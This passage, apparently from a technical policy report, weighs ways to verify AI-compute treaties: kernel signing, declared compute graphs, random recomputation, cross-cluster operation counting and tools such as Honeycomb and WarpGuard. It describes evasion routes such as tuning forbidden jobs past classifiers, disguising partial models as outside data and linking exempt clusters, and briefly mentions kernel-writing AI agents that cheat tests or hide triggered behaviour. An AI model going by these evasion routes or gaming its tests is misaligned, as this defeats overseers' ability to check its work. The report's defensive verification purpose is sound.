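The parties could instead check what ptxas produces. *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) presents a tool that translates SASS back into LLVM IR, which reviewers could compare with the original program. The tool supports 47 instructions on Turing GPUs, which cover 88% of the instructions in popular CUDA libraries. Wan and colleagues translated 11 kernels and confirmed that 5 of the translations behave correctly. That is too few for an authority to rely on, and Turing dates from 2018.

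AMD hardware suits this approach better because its Triton compiler is open source. Each state could read the compiler, build it with its own tools and apply Wheeler's test to the C++ compiler used to build it. Booth can also compile Triton source to AMD machine code without LLVM, which would give the parties a second compiler to test against. So far it does this only for AMD's RDNA graphics chips, not the chips AMD sells for training large models.

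## The case for checking kernels or computations instead of signatures

A laboratory could pass every check described so far and still break a rule, because a signature doesn't show what a kernel is for. Critics of signing conclude that it checks the wrong thing. An authority usually wants to know how much computation went into a model, how many accelerators worked on it, or whether the job updated the model's weights. These are properties of a whole workload, which may consist of millions of kernel launches, and a signature identifies only one kernel.

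Measurements of language models show that kernels reveal little about what a chip is being used for. A model processes a request in two phases. In prefill it reads the prompt, and in decode it generates the answer one token (roughly a word) at a time. The phases load the chip very differently, but *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that large matrix operations dominate both, and that the five most time-consuming kernels take over 90% of the time in prefill and over 85% in decode. Training also depends on matrix multiplication, so a permitted training run and a forbidden one could launch the same files.

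### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne describe four alternatives that the guarantee processor could carry out.

The simplest option is to keep records for a later audit. The device takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores their hashes in secure hardware. In an audit, the developer hands over the snapshots, along with the code and data that account for the changes between them. The device could also log the kernels. Inspectors would see a lot of secret material, and they might need a long time to confirm that the workload wasn't designed to mislead them. To protect secrets, the authority could agree to wait before reading the logs, or to open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

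Automatic scanning exposes less. A classifier estimates what kind of job is running from power consumption, memory use, traffic between accelerators and perhaps the kernels. It will sometimes be wrong, and an operator who doesn't mind getting caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. This is riskier for an operator who wants to stay hidden, because the authority could later run an improved classifier on old logs. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model could review the logs locally, so that nothing leaks.

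The third method asks the developer to declare a compute graph, a list of operations on blocks of data and of transfers between chips. Either the developer submits the whole graph before the job starts (a static declaration), or the host declares each operation as it happens (a dynamic one). The device checks whether the accelerator did what the host declared and whether the graph as a whole obeys the rules.

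Finally, a restricted framework could be the operator's only way to access the hardware. If the framework has no function for a forbidden operation, nobody can request that operation. The framework could also require developers to state a model's size before training, which makes a size limit easy to check. Adapting PyTorch would save work, but its developers didn't write it to withstand hostile users.

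These methods cope with run-time compilation to different degrees:

| Method | Does it tolerate kernels compiled at run time? |
|---|---|
| Logging and audit | Yes. The device records a kernel when it arrives, and inspectors read it afterwards |
| Scanning | Mostly. Power and traffic don't depend on who compiled the kernel, but a classifier that reads kernels may misjudge unfamiliar ones |
| Static declaration | Yes, if the developer knows the operations in advance. Mixture-of-experts models don't fit, because their data determines the route |
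| Dynamic declaration | Yes. The host can declare an operation that nobody predicted |
| Restricted framework | Only for kernels that the framework's own compiler generates. A researcher's handwritten Triton kernel would need an exception |

Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic declaration the most valuable of the four to develop. They estimate that building a language to describe workloads and a system to check the descriptions would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate kernels into that language would take 4 more. Simple rules, such as a limit on the number of linked accelerators, would take another 4 person-years. Detecting gradient descent or reinforcement learning would take 10 or more.

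### Recomputing a random sample

A declaration is useful only if the device can detect a false one. Petrie and Aarne's general method is to recompute a random part of each result and compare it with the original.

Suppose that a job declares the multiplication of two matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096. The result has about 16.8 million entries, and each is a sum of 4,096 products. If a fraction *p* of the entries is wrong, then checking *k* random entries misses all the wrong ones with probability

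(1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the entries are wrong, 500 checks would miss the problem only 0.7% of the time. The checks need about 2 million multiplications, or 0.003% of the 69 billion needed for the whole matrix.

Sampling would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a better test in the 1970s. To check whether *AB* = *C*, the checker chooses a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. In exact arithmetic, one test catches any wrong product at least half the time, so ten independent tests miss it at most about one time in a thousand. But the checker has to read all three matrices and allow for the GPU's rounding.

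Neither test examines the kernel, so an autotuner can choose any block size and a new compiler can rearrange every instruction, as long as the result is correct to within rounding. This is their main advantage over signing for software like torch.compile.

But a correct product doesn't show that the accelerator did nothing else, so the device must also account for the rest of the chip's time. The inputs must still be in memory when the checker reads them, which is awkward when a GPU overlaps many operations. The checker also needs its own computing power. Petrie and Aarne suggest enough to keep up with one of the 192 processor groups on a Blackwell chip.

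### Counting operations across a cluster

The device can check some rules without a full compute graph, such as Petrie and Aarne's example of a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Each device counts the operations on its own accelerator, perhaps with performance counters, and keeps a table of the latest counts it has received from others. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its device attaches the table. The receiving device adds any new sources to its own table and keeps the higher count for each source it already knows.

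The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The table gives the true total of 3,000. A table for a million accelerators would take about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes they normally exchange.

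An operator could try to disguise a half-trained model as outside data so that the count of operations starts again from zero. To prevent this, the device could accept large inputs only if an auditor had inspected them or had seen their hash months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months with a limit of 10²⁶ per run and a three-month delay.

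### Matching the kernels to the source code

A verifier may also want to confirm that the kernels on a chip came from the training program the laboratory declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this "an unsolved problem" and sketches two approaches. The verifier could work out what the kernels should contain by compiling the declared source with a compiler that both sides trust, or it could reconstruct the source from the logged kernels. The first approach again requires a trusted or reproducible compiler.

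The verifier can also rerun part of the job. The laboratory saves its model's weights at intervals, and the verifier repeats the training between two randomly chosen saves on hardware that both sides have secured. The verifier can compile the source again, so it doesn't need the original cubins. But it has to either eliminate small differences in rounding or distinguish them from cheating.

The declared program could itself be dishonest. For example, it might copy finished weights out of its "training data" instead of learning anything. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier accept only programs with the structure of gradient descent. If *W* stands for the weights and *g* for the gradients (the directions in which to adjust them), each step must have the form

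*W*(*i* + 1) = *W*(*i*) + *u*(*g*(1), …, *g*(*i*))

The update rule *u* must be simple, perhaps under 10,000 characters of Python, and the verifier checks the gradients by computing them independently. A requirement like this concerns the program's purpose, but it works only for jobs that the laboratory declares, so the verifier would have to look separately for undeclared ones.

### How much data would the logs contain?

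Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of the data from logging every kernel. They assume that an accelerator processes 10 kernels per second and that 1 KB is enough to describe each:

10 kernels per second × 1 KB × 100,000 accelerators = 1 GB per second

A million accelerators would produce 10 GB of data per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. Petrie and Aarne conclude that most checks on large clusters would require splitting the analysis among many devices.

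The assumption of 10 kernels per second looks far too low for current language models. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) counts about ten launches for each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, plus three others, or 323 per token. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), the similar Llama-3-8B takes 5.27 milliseconds per token when it handles one request at a time. These figures imply about 61,000 launches per second.

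The Hopper measurements give a second estimate of the launch rate. At an assumed 5 microseconds per launch, launch overhead accounts for 29.9% of decoding time, which works out to about 60,000 launches per second. In prefill, where kernels are larger, the share is 1.3%, or 2,600 launches per second. Large training runs also use large kernels, so their rate is probably closer to the prefill figure.

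| Workload | Launches per second | Log for 100,000 accelerators at 1 KB per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's assumption | 10 | 1 GB per second |
| Llama-3-8B, prefill | 2,600 | 260 GB per second |
| Llama-3-8B, decode | 60,000 | 6 TB per second |

But the device wouldn't need 1 KB for every launch. A model usually repeats the same sequence of kernels for each token, so the device could store the sequence once and add a short entry, say 32 bytes, each time it recurs. At 190 tokens per second, that is about 6 KB per second for each accelerator and 0.6 GB per second for 100,000. The original total could therefore be about right for repetitive jobs, even though the launch rate is wrong. Logs would shrink much less for a mixture-of-experts model or for research code whose shapes keep changing. The device would still have to recognize 60,000 launches per second, which leaves 17 microseconds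 for each.

### Validating machine code with Honeycomb

Some systems check each kernel instead of the whole workload. An early example is Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, who built a validator for an AMD graphics card so that programs that don't trust each other could share it. When a program loads a kernel, Honeycomb analyses the machine code and tries to prove three properties:

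- The kernel never reads a register before something has put a value in it.
- Every memory access stays within the regions where the kernel has permission to read or write.
- Execution starts at the proper entry point and jumps only to valid places in the code.

Suppose that a kernel fills an array using 128 blocks of 256 threads, and that each thread writes one 4-byte number. Thread *t* of block *b* writes to

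address = start + 4 × (256*b* + *t*)

The last thread's write begins 131,068 bytes after the start. If the program owns at least the first 131,072 bytes from the start, no thread can write outside its memory. The developer supplies this condition with the kernel, and the validator proves that the kernel is safe whenever the condition holds. At every launch, a monitor tests the condition against the actual arguments. A signature on the kernel doesn't cover those arguments, so Honeycomb can catch some unsafe launches that a signature can't. For a matrix multiplication, the monitor made 41 such tests in about 0.04 microseconds.

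Across 23 applications, running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than normal. The language model BERT took 2% longer, and training with NanoGPT, a small program for building GPT models, took no longer. Validating NanoGPT's 73 kernels took 162 milliseconds, once per run. Each launch also took about 8 microseconds longer. That matters little for large kernels, but it would add 2.6 milliseconds to the 5.27 milliseconds Llama takes per token if none of that time overlapped with other work.

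Honeycomb rejects self-modifying code and jumps to addresses computed at run time. It also rejects accesses like `a[b[i]]`, where one array supplies the index into another, unless the developer adds a check to the kernel. NanoGPT needed 44 such checks, for its sorting kernels. Some safe code also fails because the compiler has optimized it into a form the validator doesn't recognize, and the developer then has to rewrite it.

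This design suits run-time compilation fairly well. Validation takes about 2 milliseconds per kernel, so a job could validate new code as it appears. Nobody has to trust the compiler, and the validator is short enough, at about 12,000 lines, that rivals could realistically audit it. The conditions are more of a nuisance. NanoGPT needed 1,529 of them, although Mai and colleagues wrote a script to produce the routine ones. They also found it harder to make PyTorch load the validated kernels than to validate them, and eventually modified the software underneath it.

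NanoGPT is a training program, and it passed. The three properties would hold just as well in a training run that an agreement prohibited.

### Adding checks to PTX and watching kernels run

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) inserts memory protection into the kernel instead of proving that the kernel doesn't need it. It edits the PTX ahead of time so that every load and store stays within the program's share of memory. Each share is one contiguous block whose size is a power of two, so two quick bitwise instructions can force any address into range. Jobs in Caffe and PyTorch took 4–12% longer, 9% on average.

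Guardian can protect the kernels in NVIDIA's closed libraries because those libraries include PTX. A similar tool could edit Triton's PTX at run time, before ptxas compiles it. The edit would invalidate any signature on the original PTX, and the authority would still have to trust ptxas to keep the added instructions intact.

Other systems monitor kernels while they run. One is *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, the University of Oxford and others. It is unrelated to Santos-Grueiro's defence of the same name. For each place where the host program launches a kernel, WarpGuard has a list of the kernel hashes and launch settings allowed there. It also records the path execution takes through each kernel and compares it with a map made in advance.

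The lists could expose an attack that signatures would miss. An attacker could make a robot run a different genuine model instead of its obstacle detector, and every kernel would still be on the approved list. WarpGuard's design would reveal the switch because the kernel's hash would be wrong for that point in the program. The prototype doesn't automate this comparison, so a person has to make it.

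Such detailed monitoring is slow. On a small Jetson computer, eight image-processing models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded only which functions executed, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every branch. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so dedicated hardware could help. Run-time compilation is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can map a kernel before it exists. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave such kernels for future work. They also assume an honest driver and operating system, which a treaty verifier couldn't do.

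*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a GPU's performance counters with recordings from trusted runs of the same kernel. Its proposed hardware version would slow programs by an average of 4.6%. Noise, scheduling and changes in the input alter the readings and can cause false alarms. A newly generated kernel would have no recording to compare with.

### From memory safety to purpose

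Memory safety is much easier to prove than the correctness of a kernel's results. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove that several kernels compute the right mathematical function, including a matrix multiplication for Hopper GPUs. The kernels have 454 PTX instructions in total, and the proofs are 34,034 lines long, or about 75 lines per instruction. AI models helped write the proofs, but Lean checked them, so nobody has to trust the models.

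The kernels were handwritten and simpler than a compiler's output. The proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding, and they don't show that a kernel finishes. They also assume that ptxas and the GPU work correctly and that the kernel has no undefined behavior in PTX. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, a compiler could attach one to every new kernel to show that the kernel carries out a particular operation in the declared graph, and reviewers could read the graph instead of the machine code.

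Rice's theorem limits automatic review, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Honeycomb gets around this by rejecting any kernel it can't prove safe. That works because memory safety has an exact definition and most AI kernels access memory in regular patterns. "Forbidden training" has no comparable definition at the level of a kernel. As Petrie and Aarne point out, a dynamic log avoids the theorem because it records the operations that took place and doesn't have to predict every branch, but someone still has to interpret the log.

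A classifier making that decision would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 legitimate jobs, a laboratory running 5,000 such jobs a day would get five false alarms. The laboratory might have to reveal secret work to clear each one, although Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead show a harmless job that triggers the same alarm.

Any method that relies on reading kernels also assumes that the accelerator executes what it receives, but a chip with a hidden feature could do something else. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier rerun a random sample of the logged kernels on chips that both sides have secured, to test whether the instructions mean what the verifier thinks they mean. Recomputing the results requires less trust in the accelerator, but the checker still needs an accurate view of the accelerator's memory.

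### What signatures would still contribute

Supporters of signing can accept most of this and reply that signatures make the later checks easier. If reviewers have already matched a hash to a matrix multiplication, the device can enter "matrix multiplication" in the compute graph without analysing the kernel, and log entries can be short. Reviewers can exclude interpreters and self-modifying code before a job starts, and knowing the kernels makes WarpGuard's maps and ShadowScope's recordings possible. Petrie and Aarne themselves suggest a library of predefined operations that the device can check, which is similar to a list of approved kernels.

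That help is greatest for jobs that reuse a stable set of kernels. With torch.compile, the device would constantly encounter unfamiliar hashes. A trusted compiler could sign a description of each new kernel along with the cubin, so that the device could enter the right operation in the graph. Without such a compiler, the device could still let an unknown kernel run and recompute a larger sample of its results than for a kernel that reviewers had approved.

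## Whether AI research can work from a fixed set of kernels

Strict signing is more practical when people need fewer different kernels and need new ones less often. A company that serves a finished model runs the same calculations every day. A long training run also repeats the same calculations, perhaps for months, though engineers repair and speed up its code along the way. In exploratory research, however, people change the calculations on purpose.

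### How many kernels are in use?

NanoGPT, the small training program that Mai and colleagues used to test Honeycomb, needed 73 kernels. Meta had over 8,000 kernels written in Triton, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), the company's paper on a system that writes kernels with AI. These seem to be source functions, each of which can compile to several machine-code files. At 12 files per function, as in the earlier illustration, an authority would have to sign over 96,000 files.

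The number is also growing. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that the number of model types using Triton on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, tripled in a quarter. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a dataset for training AI systems to write AMD kernels, has about 39,900 Triton kernels, including some fused kernels from Inductor. A count of the kernels in a typical compiled model would be more useful to a signing authority than either figure, but it's hard to find one.

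Running time gives a very different picture, because a few kernels do most of the work. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) profiles several models and separates highly optimized kernels, such as those in NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries, from kernels that a better version might replace:

| Workload | Time in optimized library kernels | Time in replaceable kernels |
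|---|---|---|
| Serving a 70-billion-parameter language model | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Serving a 14-billion-parameter language model | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Training the 14-billion-parameter model | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Training a recommendation model (DLRM) | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Running an image model (ResNet-50) | 36.8% | 46.1% |

Four cuBLAS kernels account for 82.8% of the 70-billion-parameter model's time. In the training run, the optimizer takes 18.2% of the time, and a new kernel could hardly make it faster because it is limited by memory bandwidth. For each of 14.7 billion parameters, the GPU has to read the weight and its gradient and write the new weight, 6 bytes in all. Moving the resulting 88 GB at 1.5 TB per second takes about 59 milliseconds, close to the measured 56 milliseconds.

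These figures support using a fixed set for language models, in both serving and long training runs. But the optimized group includes FlashAttention, which was a new kernel in 2022, so a list that an authority closed in 2021 would have left it out.

A job can also depend on a kernel that takes almost no time. Meta's ad-ranking models use over 200 operations to prepare their input data, and one missing operation can keep a model from running on a new chip. When Meta moved this preparation to separate CPU servers, the network added 10 to 20 milliseconds per request, out of a budget of less than 100. Under strict signing, an unsigned kernel would have the same effect as a missing one.

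### Libraries that compile at run time

Prebuilt libraries would be easy to sign, but some of the fastest new libraries compile their kernels at run time. *DeepGEMM*, a matrix-multiplication library from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compiles all its kernels this way. So does *DeepEP*, DeepSeek's library for moving data between GPUs in mixture-of-experts models. DeepEP's machine code doesn't exist until a job starts, which makes it harder for an authority to sign a communication library that limits how many GPUs work together.

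Serving depends on run-time compilation too. The cloud company Vultr's documentation page *Kernel Backends* describes FlashInfer as vLLM's main attention library on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. FlashInfer compiles its kernels for whichever GPU is present. If the server has no CUDA compiler, vLLM uses a slower attention kernel. In the forum thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a user posted a log in which FlashInfer failed to compile its sampling code, which chooses the next token, because a CUDA file was missing.

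*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) reports that some core parts of FlashAttention are written in Triton. FlashAttention-4, the version for Blackwell GPUs, uses CuTe DSL, a Python-based kernel language from NVIDIA that is also compiled just in time. AMD's *Kernel authoring guide* documents a similar language called FlyDSL.

Developers give several reasons for compiling late, and signed files could meet some of them:

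| Reason | Could signed files do the same? |
|---|---|
| The compiler can treat array sizes as constants, which saves registers | Only for sizes that somebody foresaw |
| One small package works on many GPU models | Yes, if the authority distributes a separate set of files for each model |
| Kernels can use a new GPU's features | Yes, once the authority has compiled and signed them for that GPU |
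| Developers can try many versions quickly | No, unless the trial versions run on exempt accelerators |

The point about registers comes from *DeepGEMMPerTensor*, a library closely modelled on DeepGEMM. A contributor to *Why does mojo build with matmul_gpu generate different kernels for different M*, a forum thread about the Mojo programming language, mentions package size and new features. PyTorch's copy of cuBLAS is several gigabytes because it includes code for several GPU generations. PyTorch cites faster development as an advantage of CuTe DSL, since every version of a C++ kernel must be fully compiled with nvcc.

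A finished model's main calculation multiplies an *M* × *K* matrix of data by a *K* × *N* matrix of weights. The model fixes *K* and *N*, so only *M*, the number of tokens in the batch, changes between requests. An operator could choose a few values of *M*, such as 16, 64 and 256, get kernels signed for those, and pad a batch of 37 tokens to 64. A researcher deciding how wide to make a model also has to vary *K* and *N*.

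NVIDIA's *Just-In-Time (JIT) Compilation in cuEST* describes a scientific library that supports run-time compilation but uses precompiled kernels when that isn't available. If more libraries did this, a strict rule would slow jobs down instead of stopping them.

### How much speed would a freeze cost?

Suppose that an authority closed its list and a job had to use existing library kernels. The loss depends on how much of the job better kernels could have covered. If they could run *s* times as fast and would replace a share *f* of the running time, they would cut the job's total time by

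*f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

Kernels twice as fast would save about 4% of the time when serving the 70-billion-parameter model, 8% when training the 14-billion-parameter model and 21% when training the recommendation model. The "realistic" estimates in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* are much lower, at 1.3%, 2.4% and 6.2%. They appear to be based on kernels only about 17% faster.

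Some replacements do much better than that. *KernelEvolve* includes a test of a one-dimensional convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along a sequence, on an H100 with 16-bit numbers. PyTorch's ordinary version launched five kernels, three of which only rearranged data. A well-known workaround, which treats the sequence as a two-dimensional image, launched four. Meta's system produced a version with two:

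| Input (sequences × channels × length) | PyTorch | PyTorch with workaround | KernelEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 96 × 200, the size Meta uses | 0.342 ms | 0.241 ms | 0.149 ms |
| 64 × 768 × 1,024, a size chosen at random | 0.715 ms | 0.554 ms | 1.128 ms |

The new kernel was 1.62 times as fast as the workaround at the size Meta cared about, but only half as fast at the other size. Researchers limited to a list of such specialized kernels could therefore lose speed whenever they changed a model's dimensions. Meta keeps the library versions and chooses between them and the new kernel based on the input.

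Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, reports over 60% more inference throughput on NVIDIA GPUs for a whole advertising model that already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. It also reports over 25% more training throughput for another advertising model on MTIA. Language models would probably gain less, because they spend more of their time in matrix multiplication than recommendation models do.

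Attention is an exception, because it matters a lot in language models and handwritten kernels can be much faster than a general compiler's. In *JAXBench* (2026), hand-tuned TPU kernels for eight operations averaged 2.08 times the speed of XLA's code. The run time of one attention operation fell from 25.2 to 6.5 milliseconds. Two of the hand-tuned kernels were slightly slower than XLA's.

Freezing the set of kernels might not slow down plain matrix multiplication. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that Triton typically reaches 80–95% of the speed of cuBLAS, which is prebuilt. Autotuning may also be less necessary here than for other operations. *tritonBLAS* (2025) describes a library that calculates near-optimal settings from the GPU's bandwidth and instruction timings instead of timing candidates. The library still compiles its kernels at run time, but an authority wouldn't have to sign versions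 that exist only for comparison. Helion kernels, by contrast, are substantially slower without a search.

Most of these gains don't require compiling kernels during the job that uses them. Meta found its convolution kernel in a separate search, so an authority could have signed it before deployment. A list that accepted new kernels after a short review would preserve most of the speed for serving and long training runs. It would mainly burden the people searching for new kernels.

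### New architectures

A fixed list of kernels can quickly become outdated, as DeepGEMM's history shows. An earlier description of *DeepGEMM* covers 8-bit matrix multiplication on Hopper GPUs, with a single core kernel function. The 2026 version adds 4-bit multiplication, a kernel that combines mixture-of-experts calculations with communication between GPUs, and a scoring step for a newer form of attention.

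Serving software also changes quickly. SGLang, a program for serving language models, maintains its own branch of DeepGEMM, partly so that its developers can add kernels sooner. SGLang's *sgl-deep-gemm 0.2.9* (2026) came out on 18 November. An operator could keep an older version for a model it already serves, but might need the new one for its next model.

Researchers can usually build a new architecture from existing operations if they accept that it runs slowly. That may be enough for a first test, but sometimes it needs too much memory. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other token, so 100,000 tokens produce 10 billion scores. At 2 bytes each, they take 20 GB per attention head, and a model has many heads. A fused kernel like FlashAttention processes the scores in blocks and never stores the full table. Without such a kernel, some experiments with long texts wouldn't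 fit on the GPU.

### When AI systems write the kernels

AI systems have made new kernels much cheaper to produce. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one type of chip. Its system does the work in hours:

1. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and a performance goal.
2. A language model writes several candidate kernels, usually in Triton.
3. The system compiles each candidate, compares its results with PyTorch's and times it on the chip.
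4. The system picks promising candidates, and the language model rewrites them using the error messages and timings.
5. The search ends when it reaches the goal, stops improving or runs out of budget.

The search for the convolution kernel took 300 steps, and the final version was over three times as fast as the early drafts. Meta reports that it explores hundreds of alternatives in a search and evaluates thousands of candidates in parallel on its servers.

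*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a Google system tested on 50 TPU tasks. For each task, five agents worked separately for five rounds, and the system kept the fastest correct kernel. These kernels averaged 1.62 times the speed of XLA's code, with a real improvement on 34 tasks. On the eight tasks that already had human-written kernels, the system's kernels averaged 2.32 times the speed of the reference code, while the human-written ones averaged 2.02 times. The system also wrote kernels for recent designs such as DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention.

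The agents needed feedback to do this. When a language model wrote 100 versions of each kernel without seeing any results, it produced a working kernel for only 10 of the 50 tasks. A strict admission check would cut off much of that feedback.

In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) ran over a thousand kernel-writing agents at once on a benchmark for NVIDIA's B200. Their kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions on 209 problems. Dumoulin concludes that such a search is limited by how quickly kernels can be measured reliably, not by the number of agents. A laboratory would therefore want many accelerators that accept unsigned kernels.

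PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an average speedup of 1.56x over default torch.compile on 100 tasks. Benchmarks like these mostly test single operations, so their averages are weak evidence of the speedup in a complete training run.

An authority could still keep up if it reviewed only the winning kernel from each search. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 searches a day with 300 candidates each, and a reviewer needs 10 minutes per kernel. Reviewing all 6,000 candidates would take 1,000 hours a day, while reviewing the 20 winners would take a little over three. At least one company already has a similar step. Together AI's new compiler uses AI agents to rewrite kernels, but an engineer has to approve every change before it reaches production (Cross, 2026, *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*). The company does this to protect its own service.

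Reviewers would need more than the agents' test results. Wang and colleagues accept numerical errors of up to about 1% for most tasks and 10% for some, and they fix the tests before the agents start so that the agents can't weaken them. Meta forbids its system from calling an existing library and presenting the result as a new kernel. These rules catch an AI that cheats to get a better score, but they might not catch a kernel that passes every test and does something else when a hidden condition is met. An operator might deliberately ask for such a kernel.

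AI could also affect compilers. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) asks whether machine learning still needs them if agents can optimize code directly. It quotes the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler, who think it does, because a small, stable compiler gives agents shared tools to build on. In that case a trusted compiler would still work, since the agents' code would have to pass through it. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a language model can replace the optimizing back end of Triton's compiler. If it can, rival states would find the model far harder to audit than LLVM, so an authority would probably have to check each finished kernel instead of relying on the compiler.

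AI agents also run experiments. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes one that proposes changes to advertising models, launches training jobs and debugs failures, with people involved in the main decisions. Meta says it increased engineering output fivefold in its first production use. More experiments would mean more new shapes and operations, even if no agent wrote a kernel directly.

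### Separate rules for research and production

One possible compromise is to require signatures on large production clusters and allow free compilation on small or isolated research clusters:

| Work | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a finished model | Signed kernels only | Libraries such as FlashInfer would have to compile before approval, not at start-up |
| Long training run | Signed kernels only, with fast approval for repairs | An urgent fix could leave thousands of accelerators idle while it waits |
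| Exploratory research | Any kernel, within limits on the size and connections of the cluster | An operator could misuse or combine the exempt clusters |

Meta already does something similar. It searches for kernels and tests them before deployment, and it sends candidates to a separate pool of accelerators. For a long training run, engineers could develop the code on a research cluster, submit the finished kernels and start the main run once the authority had signed them. To use PyTorch's `aot_compile`, they would first have to remove graph breaks and choose fixed shapes.

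A small exempt cluster can't do much large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a limit of 16 GPUs. If each GPU did 400 trillion useful operations per second, the cluster would do about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 500 years.

But an operator with 5,000 exempt clusters would have 80,000 accelerators, and if it could secretly connect them, it could train a very large model without any signed code. A signed communication library couldn't prevent this, because exempt clusters would be allowed to run their own. The guarantee processor itself would have to enforce the limit on connections.

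Sixteen GPUs are also enough to run many finished models, so the exemption would do little to support an agreement that restricts inference. It would not limit research made up of many small experiments either, because an operator could spread them over thousands of clusters.

Researchers would complain that a cluster of 16 GPUs is too small. Some problems appear only at large scale, and a kernel that exchanges data among hundreds of GPUs can't be properly tuned on 16. The authority could allow a larger research cluster if it were physically isolated and inspectors checked what left it. Isolation could keep a forbidden model from being used elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop the laboratory from training the model and learning from it.

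The division between production and research is least clear for frontier training runs, which are both. A laboratory may first use a new architecture at full scale in the run that produces its next commercial model. The compromise works best if the laboratory can finish its kernels before that run begins, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### What to measure

An operator could collect the missing evidence with an admission check that records kernels but never rejects them:

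1. For three months, the check hashes the machine code of every kernel as it loads, with separate records for serving, long training runs and exploratory research.
2. For each hash, it records the date of first use, the total running time, the compiler version and whether the kernel ran only as an autotuning candidate.
3. After the first month, the operator closes the list and counts how many later jobs need a kernel that isn't on it.
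4. The operator reruns a sample of those jobs with only the listed kernels and measures how many fail and how much slower the others are.

Without the compiler version, a routine update to ptxas could look like thousands of new kernels.

Strict signing would be practical for serving if a test showed that only a few serving jobs needed an unlisted kernel. The same test would show whether a long training run needs new kernels weekly or only after a fault. In research, the number of candidate kernels matters less than the number selected. People could review a few dozen selected kernels a day, but thousands would require a trusted compiler or checks on the computation.

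Laboratories could start with a rough estimate of how many kernel versions they compile by counting the directories in Triton's cache, since each compiled version has its own. That count would leave out kernels compiled by libraries such as DeepGEMM that don't use Triton.

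## How much waiting each scheme adds

Even if an authority approved every kernel, researchers would still have to wait for the signatures. These delays add up because researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next. But they already wait for compilers, and the delay from signing has to be compared with that.

### How long compilation takes already

In late 2024, Meta set out to speed up compilation for one of its largest recommendation models. It began with a long compilation job, for which PyTorch gives these times:

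| Stage | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamo captures the program | 100.64 | 5.5% |
| AOTAutograd derives the backward pass | 248.03 | 13.6% |
| Inductor generates and compiles kernels | 1,238.50 | 67.8% |
| The autotuner times candidate settings | 238.00 | 13.0% |
| Total, with a small remainder | 1,825.58 | 100% |

The main process spent 844 of Inductor's 1,238 seconds waiting for other processes to compile Triton kernels. The backward pass took about 80% of Inductor's time.

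Over about a year, Meta reduced the compilation time of one of its largest models from around 3,000 seconds to just under 500. (PyTorch doesn't explain why the starting figure is higher than the total in the table.) Several changes contributed:

- Worker processes now start compiling Triton kernels earlier and pass on the finished kernels, which the main process used to compile again.
- Engineers mark the array sizes that vary, so PyTorch recompiles less often.
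- They found the kernels that took longest to tune and wrote good settings for them into the code.
- A new launcher avoids generating C++ code for every Triton kernel.
- More predictable cache keys and shared archives let jobs reuse earlier results.

Smaller models compile much faster. *Keep Warm with Portable torch.compile Caches* (thomasjpfan, 2025) reports that ResNet-152, an image model, took 21.1 seconds to compile from scratch and 8.9 seconds with a cache.

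*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) timed vLLM serving a model on a server that had never run it. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, took 74.3 seconds to produce its first token, including 24.4 seconds for compilation and 6.9 for loading the weights. Reusing 34 MB of compiled code from another server saved 27.2 seconds. This is more than the compilation stage took because vLLM compiles some Triton kernels later, when it first runs the model to measure memory use. SGLang took 62 to 70 seconds longer to start the same model without its cache of compiled kernels than with it.

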